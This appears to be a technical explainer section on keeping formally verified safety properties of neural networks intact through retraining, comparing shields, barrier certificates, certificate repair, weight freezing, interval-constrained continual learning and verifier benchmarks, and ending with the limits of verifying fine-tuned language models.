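A *shield* is a separate program that checks the agent's actions and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to build one automatically from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule can cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. For example, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions rules against choosing a certain action in three consecutive states.

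Retraining can't invalidate a shield's proof, because the shield doesn't depend on the network's weights. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents this separation as an advantage over methods that build the rule into the policy and must compute a new policy when the rule changes. A shield can also protect an agent while it explores, and it improved learning in most of the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. But it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, a requirement that paper describes as unavoidable.

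On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt's labels would be enough to build a simple shield that replaces any unsafe greedy action with the most probable safe one. This would keep the agent out of the old holes after any update, without restricting the weights. *SafeAdapt* doesn't test such a shield. It objects that a shield leaves the policy itself unsafe and may hide that the policy has forgotten its safe behaviour. If someone copies the network without the shield, or the shield stops working, the agent can fall into a hole. A shielded agent may also fail at its task, since blocking a bad move doesn't restore the route to the goal.

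For a collision-avoidance system, engineers could use both. The shield would cover errors in training, and a verified policy would need fewer interventions.

### Barrier certificates for continuous control

Control engineers have a way of proving safety over infinitely many states. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that assigns a number to every state x and meets three conditions for some fixed λ between 0 and 1:

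- B(x) is at most zero in every starting state;
- B(x) is positive in every unsafe state;
- from any state x that isn't unsafe, the next state has a value of at most λ · B(x).

A system that starts at or below zero can then never rise above it, so it never enters an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot moves along a line, starts at position 5 or lower, and must stay below 9. At each step, its policy moves it halfway to a target at 6, so its next position is 0.5x + 3. The function B(x) = x − 8 is a barrier certificate with λ = 0.5. B is at most −3 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe region. At the next position, B equals 0.5x − 5, which is less than λB(x) = 0.5x − 4.

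Retraining can affect this proof in the same ways as it affects the small network's certificate:

- If the target moves to 8, the old certificate is still valid.
- If it moves to 8.4, the old certificate fails, because a robot at 8 now moves to 8.2, where B is positive. The robot is still safe, and x − 8.5 is a valid certificate.
- If it moves to 10, no certificate exists. A robot starting at 5 goes to 7.5, 8.75 and then 9.375, which is unsafe.

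For more complicated systems, the certificate can be a neural network too. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a controller and its certificate together, with a verifier in the loop. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), also covers *Lyapunov functions*, which are used similarly to prove stability. A Lyapunov function is like an energy that keeps falling until the system comes to rest.

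*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses certificates of the second kind in retraining. After training, a solver searches for a certificate for the new controller. If it finds none, training resumes with a penalty based on how much the certificate's conditions are violated. The paper calls this penalty a heuristic, and only the final check provides the guarantee, as in Pham and Sun's method. The check proves that the system returns to its resting point, but doesn't by itself prove that the system avoids an obstacle on the way.

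### Repairing the certificate near a new obstacle

A certificate can also become invalid when the world changes and the weights don't. If a pothole appears on the robot's line between 7 and 7.5, the function x − 8 is negative there, although it would have to be positive. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, draw a box around the new obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they try three remedies in turn:

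1. Keep the policy and change only the certificate, which they reduce to a linear program.
2. Change the policy and the certificate together.
3. Retrain inside the box.

Two halves that are each valid may not be valid together, because the system can cross the border of the box. At each crossing, the certificate's value after the step must be at most λ times its value before, with a separate λ for each side. The program computes which crossings are possible and checks the worst case in both directions.

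Lv and colleagues tested the repair on four control problems with five new obstacles. It succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. Where retraining succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times as fast. The repaired policies earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the originals. A shield could handle the same obstacles, but Lv and colleagues argue that its repeated interventions become inefficient when an obstacle is permanent.

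The method checks the certificate's conditions at finitely many grid points and covers the points in between by assuming limits on how fast the system, the policy and the certificate can change from one point to another. The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of measurements in a state. With 17 measurements, halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 131,072.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments on a simulated running robot with a state of exactly that size. The robot must stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly loses and regains a leg. In another task, a robot arm must do everyday jobs without tipping over a coffee mug. Coursey and colleagues tested methods for safe learning, methods for preventing forgetting, and combinations of the two. Existing methods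 generally failed to keep the robots safe and preserve their performance on old tasks at the same time, and the team's two new variants of EWC only partly solved the problem. The experiments treat safety as a limit on average violations, which is much weaker than a proof that the robot never breaks the rule.

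## Is it enough to freeze the old weights and add new ones?

An old output can change only if a weight it depends on changes or a new neuron starts to feed into it. A trainer can rule out both by *freezing* the old weights and adding neurons that take input from the old neurons but never feed back into them. Every old output then stays exactly the same, so every proof about the old outputs still holds and the trainer doesn't have to verify anything again. The old outputs also keep any properties that nobody wrote down.

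A network whose old weights are frozen can learn new outputs but can't correct old ones. In the small network, the new example (0.7, 0.4) has the label B, but with the weights frozen at k = 1 the output there stays at 0.8, which means class A. Pham and Sun similarly object to complete freezing because old neurons may capture outdated features that need light tuning. Their method penalises changes to the old weights instead of forbidding them.

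A trainer can also relax the rule without losing the proof, by letting a new neuron feed an old output if the neuron is provably zero throughout the protected region. Suppose the trainer subtracts 9·ReLU(x1 − 0.6) from y. On the square, x1 is at most 0.6, so this term is zero and the old proof still holds. At the new example the term is 0.9, so the output falls to −0.1 and the network learns the label B. One such neuron isn't always enough, because a neuron that is zero on several regions is also zero everywhere between them and can't correct an example there.

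### Progressive networks and PackNet

Progressive neural networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, freeze every old column of neurons and add a new column for each task.

PackNet, which Mallya and Lazebnik introduced in 2018, keeps the network the same size. After training on a task, it removes the weights that matter least, briefly retrains the rest and freezes them. The next task reuses the removed weights. To run an old task, PackNet switches off the weights that later tasks added. Removing weights and retraining the rest changes the network's outputs, so a trainer has to prove any property after the freeze. The proof then stays valid for that task, but each task leaves fewer free weights for the next.

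Both designs require the task's identity at test time, because it determines which column's output to use in a progressive network and which weights to switch off in PackNet. In *HINT*, Krukowski and colleagues describe such methods as designed especially for task-incremental learning, where new classes never compete with old ones.

### When a new class outscores an old one

Freezing the old weights is not enough when old and new classes share one set of labels. Suppose we freeze the small network at k = 1, where class A's score is y = h1 − h2 and class B's is zero, and add a class C with the score 2·h1. On the square, h1 is at least 0.8 and h2 is never negative, so A's score is at most h1, and C's score is higher than both A's and B's. The network therefore outputs C at every point of the square, even though the old weights haven't changed.

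The old proof that y is positive is still correct. A positive y used to imply that the class is A, but the class now also depends on C's score, which the proof doesn't cover.

Ordinary training tends to cause this failure. If all the new examples belong to class C, the loss falls whenever C's score rises relative to the others, and no term in the loss keeps that score low on the square.

To restore the property, the trainer has to bound C's score. The old certificate guarantees that A's score is at least 0.6 throughout the square, so proving that C's score stays below 0.6 there is enough. If C's score is 2·h1 + b and h1 can reach 1.2, then C's score can reach 2.4 + b, so b must be below −1.8.

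This condition is stricter than necessary, because A's lowest score and C's highest don't occur at the same input. A's lead over C is −h1 − h2 − b, and a verifier can bound this difference directly.

| Comparison of the scores | Requirement on b |
|---|---|
| C's highest score against A's lowest, from the certificate | below −1.8 |
| Interval bound on the difference | below −1.4 |
| Exact minimum of the difference | below −1.2 |

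The choice of bounding method can decide whether the network learns the new class. Suppose one example of class C is at (0.8, 0.8), where A scores 1.6 and C scores 3.2 + b. C wins only if b is above −1.6. Bounding the difference between the scores allows b = −1.5, which meets both requirements, but no value of b meets both when the scores are bounded separately.

Freezing still makes the problem easier. If the new outputs take input only from frozen neurons, the stored ranges of those neurons stay valid. During training, the trainer can enforce one condition on the new weights for each pair of an old property and a new class. Each condition is convex, meaning any weighted average of two permitted settings is also permitted, and standard solvers handle such problems well. With 25 old properties and five new classes, as in each of Pham and Sun's image experiments, there would be 125 conditions.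 Their plain retraining lost all 50 image properties, but it also changed old weights, so we can't tell from the results how many losses came from the new outputs alone.

### Other ways a frozen network can fail

Some layers contain numbers that change during training even when the weights are frozen, such as the running averages in batch normalisation. If new data update these averages, the old outputs change. Suppose the small network subtracted a running average from y, and this average was 0.2 at the time of the proof. The output would then be at least 0.4 on the square. If the new data raise the average to 1.1, the output at the centre becomes −0.1, so the label there is B. To prevent this, the trainer can freeze the averages too, or keep a separate set for each task.

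A system may also choose the wrong task. When the input doesn't come with a task label, a common rule is to run every task's network on it and use the output of the one with the lowest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probabilities. If the right network gives its two classes 90 and 10 per cent, its entropy is 0.33. If a network for another task gives 95 and 5 per cent, its entropy is 0.20, so the system uses the wrong network's output. A proof about the right network doesn't help here, because the system doesn't use that network's output.

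To guarantee the final answer, a verifier has to prove that the right network has the lowest entropy throughout the region. Each new task adds another network that could have lower entropy there, so the new network can make the property false without changing any old weight, as class C did.

### Generating weights for each task

Instead of storing a network for every task, a trainer can use a hypernetwork to generate its weights from a short vector, called a *task embedding*. HNET, the method of this kind that von Oswald and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the hypernetwork on the new task and adds a penalty:

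β · average over earlier tasks of ‖old generated weights − new generated weights‖²

The penalty usually keeps the old tasks' weights close to their earlier values but doesn't freeze them, so a proof about the earlier values may not apply after retraining.

*HINT* gives each task a box of embeddings. It can also look for one embedding that serves all tasks by intersecting the boxes, which are designed to always overlap because they all contain zero. With M coordinates and a width setting γ, each box's centre is within γ/M of zero in every coordinate, and the box extends γ/M from its centre in both directions.

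However, an embedding in the intersection may not work well. The paper's theorem assumes that every embedding in a task's box still gives the right answers for that task after all training has ended. Embeddings in the intersection lie in every box, so under this assumption they give the right answers for every task. The assumption covers individual examples rather than whole input regions, and Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while the penalty remains effective. On Split CIFAR-100, the shared embedding reached only about 15 per cent accuracy.

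As with PackNet, the results depend heavily on knowing the task. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, *HINT* scored 90.9 per cent in the task-incremental setting, 74.0 in the domain-incremental setting and 24.2 in the class-incremental setting. These scores were about 18, 5 and 5 points higher than InterContiNet's. On Split CIFAR-100 with known tasks, *HINT* scored 77.5 per cent, compared with 72.4 for PackNet.

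### How SHIELD trains for certificates

Unlike *HINT*, which uses intervals for the weights, *SHIELD* uses them for the inputs. Krukowski and colleagues first posted it in June 2025 and published it in 2026 in CVPR Findings, a computer vision conference publication. The method keeps HNET's hypernetwork and penalty but trains every task's network to be certifiable. It does this by training on the ordinary loss plus the worst-case loss over a box of radius ε around each training image.

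Wide boxes make early training unstable, so each task begins with the ordinary loss alone. Over the first half of training, the radius grows from zero to ε and the share of the worst-case loss grows from zero to one half. Both then stay constant.

The final version adds *Interval MixUp*. MixUp is an older technique that trains on blends of two images. With λ between 0 and 1, Interval MixUp uses

- the blended image λ·xₐ + (1 − λ)·x_b;
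- a box of radius |2λ − 1|·ε around it;
- λ times the loss for the first image's label, plus 1 − λ times the loss for the second's.

The box has almost its full size near a real image and shrinks to a point halfway between two images. On the small network, blending the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), with the new example at λ = 0.75 gives (0.55, 0.475). If ε is 0.1, the box there has a radius of 0.05, and the loss counts the point as three quarters A and one quarter B. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, so the worst-case loss is overestimated by less. Blending also makes a class boundary less likely to fall right next to a real image.

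### Results with known and unknown tasks

Krukowski and colleagues tested *SHIELD* on four sequences of ten tasks. Each permuted-digits task scrambles the pixels differently, and each Split miniImageNet task has five classes of photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last task. The results for known tasks include Interval MixUp.

| Dataset | Training radius | Known task: original | Known task: AutoAttack | Unknown task: original | Unknown task: AutoAttack |
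|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted digits | 0.01 | 98.0 | 80.1 | 97.5 | 79.8 |
| Rotated digits | 0.01 | 98.3 | 82.9 | 42.3 | 36.9 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 23.1 | 15.2 |
| Split miniImageNet | 2/255 | 62.7 | 57.9 | 19.2 | 12.7 |

In the last two columns, the system chooses the task by lowest entropy, and an answer counts as correct only if both the task and the class are right. Accuracy hardly falls with scrambled pixels because the scrambling makes the task easy to identify. Rotated digits are harder because a digit at one angle can resemble a digit at another. Krukowski and colleagues call this setting class-incremental. They report no domain-incremental results, in which the system would only have to name the right digit.

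*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images with both a correct label and a certificate. With the full training method, it stays close to ordinary accuracy, and it is much higher with Interval MixUp than with plain interval training. Krukowski and colleagues plot it for known tasks on all four datasets but don't give the numbers. For unknown tasks, they report only accuracy under attack.

The certificates probably don't cover the attacks in the table. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under any attack that stays within the certified radius. On rotated digits, accuracy under AutoAttack is 15 points below ordinary accuracy, while certified accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy. Both can be true only if the attack changes the pixels by more than the certified radius. Krukowski and colleagues use Ru and colleagues' attack settings for these four datasets, except that they run projected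 gradient descent for 100 steps.

A longer test used 40 tasks of five classes each from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. AutoAttack and projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 2/255, and a simpler one-step attack by up to 4/255. Under AutoAttack, *SHIELD* scored 51.8 per cent and HNET, which has no defence, scored 46.4 per cent, so the interval training made a fairly small difference.

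On Split CIFAR-100, *SHIELD* beat double gradient projection by 26.5 points under AutoAttack. When Krukowski and colleagues removed its worst-case loss, accuracy under attack fell by only 6.5 points, to 56.6 per cent. This again suggests that most of the advantage comes from other differences, such as separate weights for each task, blended images or the design of the network.

### How much do the old tasks lose?

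*Backward transfer* is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between when the network learned each one and the end of the sequence. Krukowski and colleagues report values for known tasks with Interval MixUp of −0.05 on permuted digits, −0.08 on rotated digits, −0.41 on Split CIFAR-100 and −0.18 on Split miniImageNet. They don't report it for unknown tasks.

These figures appear to be percentage points, although the same tables give the older methods' figures as fractions. If −0.41 were a fraction, average accuracy on the first nine tasks would have fallen by 41 points. It ended at 63.8 per cent or more, so it would have had to start above 100 per cent. Double gradient projection's −0.13 is a fraction, meaning a loss of 13 points. *SHIELD* therefore lost much less accuracy on earlier tasks than the older method, although the paper describes SHIELD's backward transfer on this dataset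 as slightly worse.

Backward transfer measures only accuracy on the original images. A network can keep that accuracy while losing certificates, so the same measure would be useful for certified accuracy.

### Was it the first certified method?

Krukowski and colleagues call *SHIELD* "the first certifiably robust continual learning method". As worded, the claim is wrong, because Pham and Sun had already published their method in 2024. It kept all 50 of their local robustness certificates on digits and photographs through retraining, and *SHIELD* doesn't cite their paper.

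Krukowski and colleagues also claim the first substantial certified robustness in class-incremental learning. Pham and Sun had already added five new classes to their image networks' shared set of labels, and the verifier accounted for the new classes' scores. The evidence for *SHIELD* in this setting comes from attacks, which can't prove robustness.

A narrower claim may be justified. Pham and Sun certified 25 chosen images per dataset, while *SHIELD* trains for certificates on every task in sequences of ten and measures them on whole test sets.

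### Keeping a proof and training for new ones

The two methods also have different goals. Pham and Sun start with particular properties and check each one on the final weights. *SHIELD* makes it likely that a network will have many certificates when it finishes learning a task, but doesn't protect any particular one. If 90 of 100 images have certificates after the first task and 90 have them at the end, up to ten of the original certificates may have been lost and replaced by certificates for other images. That may be acceptable for an image classifier, but a collision-avoidance network has to keep specific properties, such as property 3.

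Training for certificates doesn't prevent forgetting either. Krukowski and colleagues replaced the hypernetwork with elastic weight consolidation on one shared network, but kept the interval training and Interval MixUp. Accuracy on the original images fell from 98.0 to 58.8 per cent on permuted digits and from 67.5 to 16.0 per cent on Split CIFAR-100. A network that misclassifies an image can't have a valid certificate for the image's correct label, so it must also have lost most of its certificates on Split CIFAR-100.

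When the task is known, a trainer can combine the two goals by saving a copy of the generated weights after each task and using that copy for the task. Later changes to the hypernetwork can't affect the copy, so proofs about it stay valid. This may also save memory. In a smaller version of the digit experiments, the hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 50 neurons, so it needs 50 weights and a bias for every weight it generates. Saving ten networks takes only ten numbers per generated weight. A hypernetwork of this design uses less memory than the saved copies only after about 50 tasks.

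## What do preserved properties cost in accuracy, over many retrainings and in larger networks?

Keeping a property is harder when a network keeps learning new tasks than when it is retrained once. Pham and Sun tested the harder case by retraining networks four times in a row. They split MNIST into five pairs of digits, from 0 and 1 to 8 and 9, and CIFAR-10 into five pairs of classes. After training on the first pair, they proved local robustness at 25 random test images. They added no properties after that. Before each retraining, they added two outputs and widened every hidden layer by 10 neurons for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10.

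The table gives accuracy in per cent on all classes learned so far. The columns are the same as for the single retrainings. "Samples" adds synthetic inputs from the preconditions, "old data" adds a fifth of the original data instead, and "full" is the whole method. Plain retraining lost all 25 properties the first time and never regained any. The three variants with synthetic samples kept all 25 at every stage. Only the count for old data varied, so the table shows it in brackets.

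| Classes learned | Plain | Samples | Full | Old data (properties kept) | Full and old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 (25) | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 (22) | 97.8 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 | 93.3 (24) | 93.7 |
| 8 | 24.6 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 91.7 (24) | 92.3 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 90.1 (25) | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10: 2 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 (25) | 88.7 |
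| 4 | 38.9 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 67.9 (18) | 57.4 |
| 6 | 26.9 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 48.6 (15) | 45.7 |
| 8 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 30.4 | 46.1 (17) | 38.6 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 45.8 (8) | 33.8 |

On MNIST, the full method without old data kept every property, but accuracy fell to 34.2 per cent. The final network recognised 64.4 per cent of the 0s, 78.1 per cent of the 1s, 95.2 per cent of the 8s and 96.9 per cent of the 9s. Its accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 was 0.0 per cent. The trainer had neither data nor properties for those six digits during the last retraining.

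### What the count of properties hides

A score of 25 out of 25 doesn't reflect the loss of six digits, because none of the 25 properties concerns them. It is misleading even for 0 and 1, because the final network misclassified more than a quarter of the test images of these two digits. If the certified images had been typical of those test images, the chance of all 25 keeping their labels would have been only about 1 in 4,000. They kept their labels because the trainer had rehearsed samples from around them in every retraining.

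On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss is clearest when old data are available. Replaying old data alone reached 45.8 per cent accuracy and kept 8 properties, while adding the full method reached 33.8 per cent and kept 25. Keeping the 17 extra properties meant losing 12 percentage points, or about 1,200 of the 10,000 test photographs. Pham and Sun attribute the loss to the penalty for leaving the certificates' ranges, but the full method also penalises changes to old weights when a network grows, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Few people would accept this loss to protect 17 photographs within a radius smaller than one brightness level, though it might be worth accepting if the properties covered 17 dangerous flight situations.

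Properties can also be lost temporarily without affecting the final count. On MNIST, replaying old data alone ended with all 25 properties and slightly higher accuracy than the full method with old data, but three of the properties no longer had a proof after the first retraining. Anyone who used the network at that point would have relied on properties it may not have had.

Four other figures should therefore accompany the count:

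- the accuracy on each task separately, because an average can hide a task at zero;
- the share of fresh test images, from every task, that the network labels correctly and a verifier certifies, because the trainer hasn't rehearsed their surroundings;
- the lowest count after any retraining;
- the accuracy of a network retrained on the same data without the constraints, which shows what the properties cost.

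### How constraints accumulate

All the properties in this experiment date from the first stage, so it doesn't test what happens when every task adds new ones. With 25 new properties per task, the last retraining would have to preserve 100 properties and would include 1,000 synthetic samples. Pham and Sun expect new properties to help accuracy, because the digits in the middle would then get the same protection as 0 and 1. They also warn that accumulated certificates can reduce performance, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

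The accumulation is easier to see in methods that confine the weights to a safe region. In InterContiNet, each task's box lies inside the previous one, so no weight can leave the interval it got after the first task. If every task halved the intervals, they would be about a millionth of their original width after 20 tasks.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* reports that higher accuracy thresholds shrink the boxes faster and leave less room for later tasks, though even the strictest setting left some. In the Fashion-MNIST run described earlier, a threshold of 95 per cent guaranteed about 90.5 per cent accuracy on the first task. With a threshold of 5 per cent, first-task accuracy stayed above 90 per cent throughout, although the proof guaranteed only about 5 per cent.

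The paper adds up the radii of all the intervals to measure how much room the weights still have to move. It uses this sum rather than the volume of the box because the volume drops to zero as soon as one weight is fixed. But like the volume, the sum can be large even when the weights that the next task needs can barely move.

A longer test used 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each, with the task identified at test time. InterContiNet could still learn new tasks at the end and performed about as well as the weight-penalty methods. Learning without forgetting, which has no guarantee, did far better than all of them. The test used a threshold of 5 per cent, so even a perfect score on a task guaranteed only 5 per cent accuracy afterwards, while guessing among five classes gives 20 per cent. The test shows that nested boxes can leave room for 20 tasks when the guarantee is almost worthless.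 It is still unknown whether they can do so with a useful guarantee.

The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can recover some room by recomputing the region from stored examples. In the class-incremental tests, it could do this up to seven times per task. On the MNIST digits, it stopped recomputing once accuracy on the new task reached 65 per cent, a modest target for that dataset.

### Three causes of conflict

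When a network can't learn a new task inside its safe region, the remedy depends on the cause. The small network whose only free weight is k can fail for three reasons. Its property requires class A on the whole square from 0.4 to 0.6. The property holds for k below 5, but interval bounds prove it only for k below 4. The table shows three possible new examples, each labeled B.

| New example | k it needs | Cause of the conflict | Remedy |
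|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.45) | at least 4.6 | interval bounds are too loose | use a stronger verifier |
| (0.7, 0.5) | at least 6 | k alone can't satisfy both requirements | change other weights or add neurons |
| (0.55, 0.5) | at least 21 | the example lies inside the square | change the label or the property |

An earlier section showed that k = 4.8 satisfies both requirements for (0.7, 0.45), and that DeepPoly can prove it. A trainer who suspects this kind of conflict can let the weights leave the region and run a stronger verifier on the new weights.

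For (0.7, 0.5), the trainer can keep k at 1 and add a neuron that is zero on the square, as in the last section. Subtracting 11·ReLU(x1 − 0.6) lowers the output at the new example to −0.1.

The example (0.55, 0.5) is different because no network of any size can put the same point in both classes. Likewise, no network can satisfy two properties whose preconditions overlap and whose postconditions are incompatible. For example, property 3 of ACAS Xu forbids "clear of conflict" and property 10 requires it. If someone widened property 10 to include even one situation that property 3 covers, no retraining method could keep both.

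A trainer can find such contradictions before retraining, without running a network. Two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap in every coordinate, so checking the 7,750 pairs among 125 properties takes very little computation. But checking pairs can miss some contradictions. If three properties limit the same input's label to A or B, to B or C, and to A or C, any two of them have a label in common, but no label satisfies all three.

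### Which property should go?

The trainer may not have to give up a whole property. If the new requirement covers only a small part of the old precondition, cutting that part out leaves a narrower property that can still hold. Removing one box from another leaves at most two smaller boxes per input dimension, so a property of ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, would become at most ten properties. The trainer also has to leave a gap between the old and new regions, because a ReLU network's output is continuous and can't jump from one label's scores to another's at a border.

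If neither requirement can be narrowed, the choice between them depends on why each was adopted. Property 3 exists because an aircraft approaching head-on is dangerous, so a new dataset that contradicts the property is probably wrong. A robustness property around a photograph depends on the label someone gave the photograph, and should be dropped if that label is wrong. An old property may also have lost its purpose, for example because the system now uses different sensors.

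The people responsible for the requirements should make this choice before retraining starts, because otherwise it may be left to the software. For example, Pham and Sun's last repair step drops any certificate it can't fit alongside those already accepted, so the properties that protect people should be listed first.

Retiring a property also gives the weights more freedom, but whether the trainer can use it depends on how the regions are stored. A trainer who stores a separate region for each task can drop one and keep the rest. The algorithm that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues published stores only the intersection of the regions, which doesn't grow when a property is retired. In InterContiNet, dropping the first task doesn't widen any of the later boxes, so the trainer would have to compute new ones using data from the remaining tasks.

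### When to train a new network

Pham and Sun name low accuracy, along with a failed repair, as a reason to train a new network from scratch. Their MNIST network with 34.2 per cent accuracy was clearly inaccurate enough to justify this, if the training data were still available. In a comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, training on all the digits together gave about 98 per cent accuracy.

Training a new network from scratch removes the limits that come from old weights and shrunken regions, but it can't remove a contradiction between two properties. The new network also has no proofs at first. Three of the 45 collision-avoidance networks that Pham and Sun trained from scratch did not satisfy property 3. The old network should therefore stay in use until a verifier has proved every required property of the new one.

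Missing old data is the main reason to keep retraining a network instead of training a new one from scratch. With a fifth of the old data, the full method reached 89.5 per cent accuracy on MNIST after four retrainings. Someone who has only part of the old data can reasonably continue, as long as accuracy on each task stays above the level the network's users need.

### How large were the networks?

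The experiments used fairly small networks, and where the network was larger, retraining usually changed only a small part of it.

| Method and data | Network | Part changed by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and Sun, CIFAR-10, one retraining | 1,500 hidden neurons, about 1.9 million weights | all weights |
| InterContiNet, digits | 800 hidden neurons, about 480,000 weights | all weights |
| InterContiNet, CIFAR photographs | AlexNet | all weights |
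| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, digits | two convolutional layers and one dense layer | all weights |
| The same, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, about 11 million weights | the classifier on top |
| The same, text | embeddings from five language models | one linear layer |

Pham and Sun list up to 4,582 neurons for CIFAR-10, but that total includes the 3,072 input values. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say in their main text that the retrained part of ResNet18 is the final linear layer. With ten classes, that layer has about 5,000 weights, less than 0.05% of the network.

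### Why early layers freeze

Computing interval bounds on a large network is fairly fast, but the bounds get looser at every layer because each layer's calculation ignores how its inputs depend on one another.

Suppose each layer of a network turns the pair (u, v) into ((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2), so that every second layer restores the original pair. Suppose also that the biases keep every ReLU's input positive, so that ReLU changes nothing. The limits given here leave out the biases, which shift the values but don't affect how far they can vary. If u and v lie between −1 and 1, interval bounds allow values up to √2 after one layer, 2 after two and 32 after ten, although the true limit after two or ten layers is 1.

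Intervals can exaggerate a disturbance more in wider layers. With 64 neurons per layer and weights of 1/8 or −1/8 arranged in the same way, each layer multiplies the interval by 8, so four layers exaggerate the disturbance by a factor of 4,096. Trained weights don't follow this pattern exactly, but their effects also partly cancel, and intervals don't capture that.

This matters more for early weights than for late ones, because the interval for a change in the first layer grows at every later layer, while a change in the last layer goes straight to the output. In the example with four wide layers, the values leaving the first layer pass through three more, so they would have to stay within ranges 1/512 as wide as those allowed at the output. A search for a large safe region will therefore give early weights very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of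 sufficiently deep networks to become effectively frozen.

Such a network can still learn to combine its existing features in new ways, but it can hardly learn new features. New combinations may be enough for another set of similar photographs. The limitation would be a serious handicap if the new task depended on details that the early layers discard.

### What verifiers can handle

Methods that prove properties after retraining depend on what verifiers can do with the finished network. The best public comparison is an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of test problems, including these:

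| Networks | Parameters | What each property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five flight measurements |
| Transformers that classify photographs | 68,000–76,000 | changes of up to 1/255 to each pixel of one image |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to one image |
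| VGGNet16 | 138 million | changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 pixel values of one image |

The table lists the problems the organisers posed, not all of which the tools solved. It also shows that parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because the set of inputs a property covers matters too. In these examples, properties that cover every state of a system appear only with tiny networks, while those for networks with millions of parameters cover only inputs near a single image. Even among these, a property that allows one pixel to change gives the verifier far fewer inputs to cover than one that allows every pixel to change.

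The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Its developers report that a new technique more than halved the time needed to prove that a controller is stable. For ACAS Xu, the time limit was 116 seconds per property, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days. Re-verifying many small networks after every update is therefore realistic. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026, so the best tools may have improved since.

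Transformers, the design behind current language models, are still hard to verify. The two that classify photographs in the competition have only two or three layers, with three attention heads, the parts that relate different pieces of the input. The benchmark's creators deliberately made them small and replaced the usual normalisation layers. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60 per cent. Two other problem sets include transformers, but at most five inputs can vary.

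Verifiers also produce errors. Kaulen and colleagues, allowing a small tolerance for rounding errors, counted 17 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the second-placed tool and none for the winner. Some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. A developer who verifies hundreds of properties after every update will encounter such errors more often than one who verifies them once. Requiring a margin larger than the rounding error would help, as would proofs that a separate program can check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal.

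### Fine-tuning whole language models

None of these methods comes close to proving that a language model keeps its safety properties when retraining changes all its weights. A model with seven billion weights has about 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformers that classify photographs in the 2025 competition. Even with faster verifiers, someone would have to state the property mathematically. "Refuses dangerous requests" doesn't define a set of inputs, and a model produces its answer in many steps, each of which depends on the words it has already produced.

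Developers can verify a small classifier that works alongside the model. One set of problems in the competition uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that take as input 30 numbers representing a sentence. One of them detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the benchmark's creators generated rephrasings and put a box around the resulting points. The verifier must prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The creators suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems.

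Fine-tuning can undermine this arrangement without changing the classifier. If someone retrains the model that turns sentences into numbers, the same sentence may move outside its old box. The proof about the box remains correct, but it no longer covers that sentence. The developer has to either keep the part that produces the numbers fixed or compute new boxes and verify the classifier again.

A developer can also freeze the language model and retrain only a final layer, keeping that layer's weights within a safe region, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did for text classifiers. This can preserve a minimum accuracy for the classifier, but it leaves the model's text generation unverified. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers runs the training, so it can enforce the region by projecting every update back into it. It can't enforce the region on someone who downloads the weights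 and retrains them independently.
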